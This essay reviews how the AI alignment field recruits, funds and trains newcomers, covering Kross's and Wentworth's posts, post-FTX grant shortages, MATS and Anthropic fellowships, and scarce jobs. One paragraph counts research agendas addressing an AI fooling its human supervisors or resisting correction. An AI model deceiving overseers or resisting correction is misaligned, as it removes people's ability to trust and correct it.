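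Kross's test case was a deliberately silly proposal to form a research team in which each member plays one part of the brain. "The idea is dumb, it likely won't work," Kross wrote, but argued that a surviving world would have tried it. Kross could not find a LessWrong post suggesting it, though one missing post proves little. Kross also weakened the argument in a footnote that cites the many interpretations of quantum mechanics as an example of clever people's needlessly complicated solutions. In point 3, Kross had used the same interpretations as a model of healthy variety. Kross did not explain how to tell healthy variety from needless complication.

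Wentworth's account suggests a different cause. If he is right, newcomers propose ideas readily enough, but mostly the same ones, so more courage would mostly bring more duplicates. The comments on his post raise another possibility, that the field dismisses ideas too quickly. One reader worried that researchers were rejecting ideas because they might fail, when perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. Wentworth replied that surprises are certain in a new field, so a plan that breaks at the first surprise will break in practice. Quintin Pope thought the community dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He said nobody had clearly explained why rewarding an AI for making you smile was bound to fail, though he agreed that it was a terrible idea that probably would. Wentworth answered that most people should drop anything that looks unlikely to work, but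 that one or two might pursue it to diversify the field's bets. Under that rule, someone with an odd idea can expect a quick dismissal, which would discourage even people who are not vain.

In point 7, Kross wanted bullet points to become more common but did not want to ban prose. An EA Forum commenter objected that a technical style would help some readers but shut out many more, and that research that people cannot follow adds little to common knowledge. On LessWrong, a reader who thinks in bullet points agreed enthusiastically at first, but after reading further decided that prose was probably necessary. Kross replied that the clearest form depends on the task and is sometimes data or a proof.

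In a 2023 post, Kross went much further in the commenter's direction. Kross called alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share basic assumptions or methods. Unlike biologists, alignment researchers have no textbook to offer a confused newcomer. Kross therefore argued that the burden of being understood is always on the writer, and told everyone in the field to spell out every step, draw diagrams, explain each idea in several ways and repeat the main points "to the point of self-parody".

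This is a lot to expect of the people whom points 6 and 7 were meant to encourage. Someone with a fragile idea and little confidence is unlikely to post it if every step has to be laboriously clear. In a May 2023 edit, Kross admitted that the post itself was unclear in places, and added that an unclear argument isn't necessarily false and that small groups with shared assumptions need less explanation. In another edit that October, Kross conceded that the post had not considered how people should share half-baked ideas. It now suggests asking a friend for comments, using LessWrong's short-post feature, or putting "Half-Baked Idea" in the title. With either of the last two, readers know not to expect a finished argument, which is much of what Kross had wanted from bullet points.

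### Which problems researchers choose

By December 2024, Wentworth had stopped hoping that the field would settle on a productive common framework. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared most of its researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. He imagined two newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. Bob takes on an easy one, gets results, and keeps his funding. Over many careers, Wentworth argued, this fills the field with people like Bob, whether or not their work is useful. He also thought that people flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to start on it, and then find reasons to justify avoiding it.

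His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He now believed nothing could replace years of technical study, a much gloomier view of training than he had taken after MATS in 2022. He assumed that most research was aimed at the wrong problems, and linked to earlier posts instead of arguing for the claim.

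An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, replied that such blanket dismissals were unfair and made theoretical research harder to promote. The organiser valued work on debate and interpretability, and thought that theory might well arrive too late while more ordinary methods succeeded. A commenter answered that mainstream research already had plenty of people, so one more researcher would do more good on the foundations. The same reasoning applies in the example, where an eleventh approach of the familiar kind added little. A critic who later reviewed Wentworth's post said that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on.

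Arb Research found about 70 research agendas in 2025, far more than the 24 entries in the 2022 survey, though it divided the field differently and searched harder. Staff are still concentrated. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs), compared with 10 to 50 in each of several smaller areas, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models. Arb's explanation of why iterative alignment might succeed is mostly a list of assumptions, including that AI progress will be smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt.

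The reviewers also guessed which of 13 core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas that address the danger that an AI's goals carry over badly to new situations, and 26 that address its ability to fool human supervisors. Only six address an AI's resistance to correction, and none addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand. The exact counts are unreliable, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and one organisation found that the review had listed its work under invented titles, but errors of that size can't explain the gap between 29 and none.

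## How newcomers train and who pays them

Point 4 of Kross's list describes a circular problem in which employers and grantmakers both want skills that newcomers can only acquire unpaid. Kross did not object to MIRI turning away people who hadn't yet learned enough, but saw nowhere good for them to learn. Universities had problems, the organisations were small and selective, and independent research depended on a patchwork of grants.

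Kross and others were taking financial risks to get round this. More cautious people might work in an ordinary job for years to save money, or decide they weren't good enough and give up. Kross thought the field was losing the wrong people, because caution is useful in alignment. This conflates caution in research with caution about money. A researcher can look hard for flaws in a plan and still be reckless with money, and many people avoid financial risk because they have children or rent to pay, whatever their temperament. The field still loses out, because savings and dependants have nothing to do with research ability.

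Kross's remedy is to pay people with little proof of ability to study full-time. This depends on tests that can identify the abilities nobody can teach, and Kross noted that IQ tests would be legal for this purpose. It also depends on people who can teach the rest, but Yudkowsky, for one, did not know how to teach the security mindset.

### Were first grants easy to get?

The EA Forum commenter who told Kross that competent beginners could get funding also called this a strength of the field. Kross replied that new contests and prizes supported this view, and hoped to be able to concede the point completely one day. A LessWrong reader also had the impression that funders would give small grants to people with few accomplishments, and asked whether Kross had ever applied for one.

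Others named programmes that already did part of what Kross wanted. CEEALAR, a residential centre for people in effective altruism, offered free room and board and a moderate stipend. Readers also suggested MATS and AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with discussion groups. Kross, an outsider who had been asking how to help since 2021, had worked through some of the course but had never heard of MATS. MATS took open applications for the first time that summer and accepted a third of applicants.

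Small grants seem to have been common in 2022, according to figures a commenter compiled under Wentworth's 2023 post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individuals, made 135 AI safety grants that year, a large number for such a small field. The median grant was $19,000. The figures leave out rejected applications, so they can't show how easy the grants were to get.

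In September 2022 David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, made the strongest claim of this kind in a comment on Wentworth's post about newcomers' bad ideas. He wrote that basically anyone who wanted to work on alignment full-time, was "at all promising" and was willing to learn already had funding for at least a few months of study. Another reader, ChristianKl, asked how he defined promising, but no answer appears in the thread. LessWrong users vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, and Manheim's comment scored minus 16 on agreement. Without a definition, the claim is close to circular, because the obvious sign that funders find someone promising is that they have funded that person.

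Wentworth's history fits Kross's account better. When a reader pointed out that he had matured as a researcher while living on grants, Wentworth replied that he had done most of that maturing before his first grant. He wanted funders to pay newcomers specifically to get through the early stage of becoming a researcher, instead of paying for research and hoping that they would learn along the way.

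### Kross's attempt to qualify

Kross described the problem from the applicant's side in an EA Forum post in May 2023. Funders and employers want evidence in advance that people know what they are doing, and people usually supply it by publishing ideas on LessWrong or a blog. But Kross was most interested in Wentworth's work on abstraction, and thought that a good idea in that area might also help people build more capable AI. The better an idea was, the more reason there was to keep it private, but then an applicant couldn't use it to impress funders or employers.

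Kross considered other kinds of proof and found problems with each. A clever new machine-learning algorithm might also speed up AI capabilities. Public notes on technical reading mostly show that the writer is conscientious. A harmless programming project takes time that could go to research. Kross wished for a standard test of the kinds of thinking alignment needs. This is the same remedy as in 2022, but here Kross presented it as a test an applicant would like to take.

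Kross lists a computer science degree, a programming job, part of a course in AI safety and some paid or volunteer work for organisations in the field, but mentions no rejected grant application. The post is therefore weak evidence about funders, whose standard may have been less strict than Kross guessed. It is better evidence that the standard was hard to see from outside. Kross was also about to join the online part of Wentworth's MATS stream that summer, and took hope from Tamsin Leake, who had very quickly gone from making independent games to running a grant-funded alignment nonprofit.

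In another 2023 post, Kross applied the logic of hits-based funding to people, and asked whether the field has a reason to encourage researchers who will probably not succeed. Investors encourage founders this way without having to believe that starting a company is the best choice for any particular founder. Kross suspected that alignment was in the same position, and thought this was probably good overall. Kross said so partly to console people who fail to get a grant or a place.

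Funders and trainees can have very different interests. In a made-up example, a year's training costs $50,000 and one trainee in a hundred makes an important discovery. Each discovery then costs $5 million, which a funder worried about human extinction would gladly pay, but each trainee has a 99% chance of giving up a year without making one. The arrangement is fair only if trainees know the odds and leave with something useful, such as skills another employer wants. The funder also gets less for its money if all hundred trainees pursue the same idea, as Wentworth thought newcomers tended to do.

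One person who answered Kross was already mentoring newcomers in the Nordic countries on this principle. Another thought that running a programme that drops more than half its people might be miserable, and that this might lead organisers to underestimate the value of such programmes. A third pointed out that money and mentors are scarce, so they go to teams that can show results, and that funders see backing an untested researcher on a hunch as unreasonable.

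### From a shortage of money to a shortage of employers

Kross wrote in the 2022 list that it would be "news to me" if the field was short of money rather than talent. Thirteen months later, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth reported that it was. For years grantmakers had told him they had money left over after funding everyone they found promising. That had reversed in the previous month or two, and grants to train junior people now made much less sense to them. Wentworth was relaying casual conversations, but the funds' own accounts match what he reported.

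Several commenters traced the change to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given heavily to effective altruist causes. Its generous grants had drawn many new people and projects into the field before it collapsed in November 2022. Commenters who said in June and September 2022 that beginners could easily get funding may well have been right, but they were describing the last months of an unusual boom.

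Beginners depended on the Long-Term Future Fund, which was much smaller than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, with a median grant of $239,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $5 million. The commenter who compiled these figures suggested that a $10,000 grant takes about as much work to assess as a $1 million one, and that a large funder with few staff therefore prefers established organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. In its *April 2023* grant recommendations (2023), it calculated that 28% of its grants from earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standards. In early July it had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly what it spent in a month.

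Marius Hobbhahn argued in September 2023 that the field also had too few employers. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and his hiring round had attracted many more good candidates than he could take. He knew of others whom both companies and training programmes had turned down. He guessed that there were 2 suitable people for each place if they had to contribute within a month of starting, and 20 if they had six months and a decent mentor. He said he had no solid method for this estimate, and as a founder he was inclined to favour starting new organisations.

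Hobbhahn also observed that most industries expect new staff to contribute little in their first months and treat that time as an investment. Alignment organisations could insist on hiring people who were useful from the first day, which he thought was convenient for them but a bad sign for the field. Independent research was no substitute, because few people with families or established careers would risk it. This concern about risk at the end of training matches the one Kross raises about the beginning.

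Hobbhahn's critics thought the shortage was of good research plans or experienced mentors, and that new organisations would have neither. He answered that people learn to lead research by leading it, and that a new group could spend its first year extending other people's work. If the group failed, its members could take their experience elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, replied that the foundation wanted to spend more but had too few staff to assess proposals. The foundation was also stricter about paying someone to start an organisation than about paying the same person to retrain, because young founders often ran into complications. Funding retraining more readily than new organisations will tend to produce trained people faster than jobs for them.

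Of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count of the field, 30 were founded in 2023 or later, and they account for about 240 of the 620 current positions. The largest of these new employers is the British government's AI Security Institute, which has an estimated 50 technical staff and did not depend on the donors Hobbhahn was addressing.

### Paid training in 2026

Programmes of the kind Kross wanted now exist on a scale not foreseen in the 2022 list. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer and did not require experience in AI safety. MATS paid each fellow $15,000 for the 12 weeks and covered housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, MATS (2026) raised the stipend to $6,400 a month. Fellows can also apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants get one.

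Anthropic's programme pays more. It was announced as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic's latest call for applicants. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page gives the stipend as $3,850 a week for four months, or about $16,700 a month, with roughly another $15,000 a month for computing. On that stipend, a cautious person with rent to pay could take part without much risk, at least for the four months.

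The difficulty for newcomers is getting into a training programme. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, an offer rate of about 5.5%. Many other research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme, recently took about 300 people in one round, but it pays no stipend, so its participants are still learning unpaid, as Kross complained.

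### Can tests find the right beginners?

MATS has also tried something like Kross's tests. For several years, applicants took a timed coding test called CodeSignal. Their scores predicted admission fairly well. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among admitted applicants, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of their work. The result held across three cohorts, and MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

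This does not prove the test was useless. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom did well on the test, and a test can weed out weak applicants without ranking the strong ones. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who like a fellow tend to score that person highly on everything. And Kross wanted to test for abilities people can't learn, which coding is not. But the rest of the application did not predict much either. Everything MATS knew about its fellows beforehand explained 8 to 34% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the cohort.

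The most consistent predictor of admission was a record of publications, and the most helpful references came from people at AI safety organisations. Kross's ideal applicant has neither publications nor such references. MATS may not require experience, but with about 18 applicants for each offer, people who have some are likely to take many of the places.

### Training places and lasting jobs

People who get into the best programmes have good prospects afterwards. MATS (2026) says that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the area. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time, and others found safety jobs elsewhere. These figures cannot show how many would have found such work without a fellowship, and MATS's figure excludes its most recent alumni, who faced the most competition.

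MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025. Between 83 and 100% of the respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but only 123 people answered, and those with good jobs were probably more willing to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So a fellowship gives people both training and the evidence of ability that employers want, which is why missing out on one matters so much.

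Across the field, lasting jobs are scarcer than training places. The estimated number of people at AI safety organisations rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or by about 230 a year. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The comparison is rough because some people complete several fellowships, others go back to university, and existing staff leave jobs that others can fill. The staff count is also too low in places. It included 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, where a researcher put the number at about 18. But even at three times the estimated rate, the field would add fewer than 700 jobs a year.

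Low acceptance rates alone would not show this, because people apply to many places at once. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says it hires about 2% of applicants even for its own operations jobs. Employers' accounts of their limits are more informative. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. They said the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire them. Organisations therefore look for people who can work alone, and trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate far more than a degree or an interview.

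A MATS mentor may meet a fellow for only an hour a week, but supervising an employee takes much more time. That may explain why MATS could turn down nearly three quarters of those who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme while employers complained that they had nobody to supervise new staff. Some of the people Teichman interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates.

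They also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools and are better at catching the tools' mistakes. A beginner could once justify a salary by running experiments for someone senior while learning to choose good ones. If AI takes over the experiments, somebody will have to pay beginners just to learn, an issue Kross raised in 2022.
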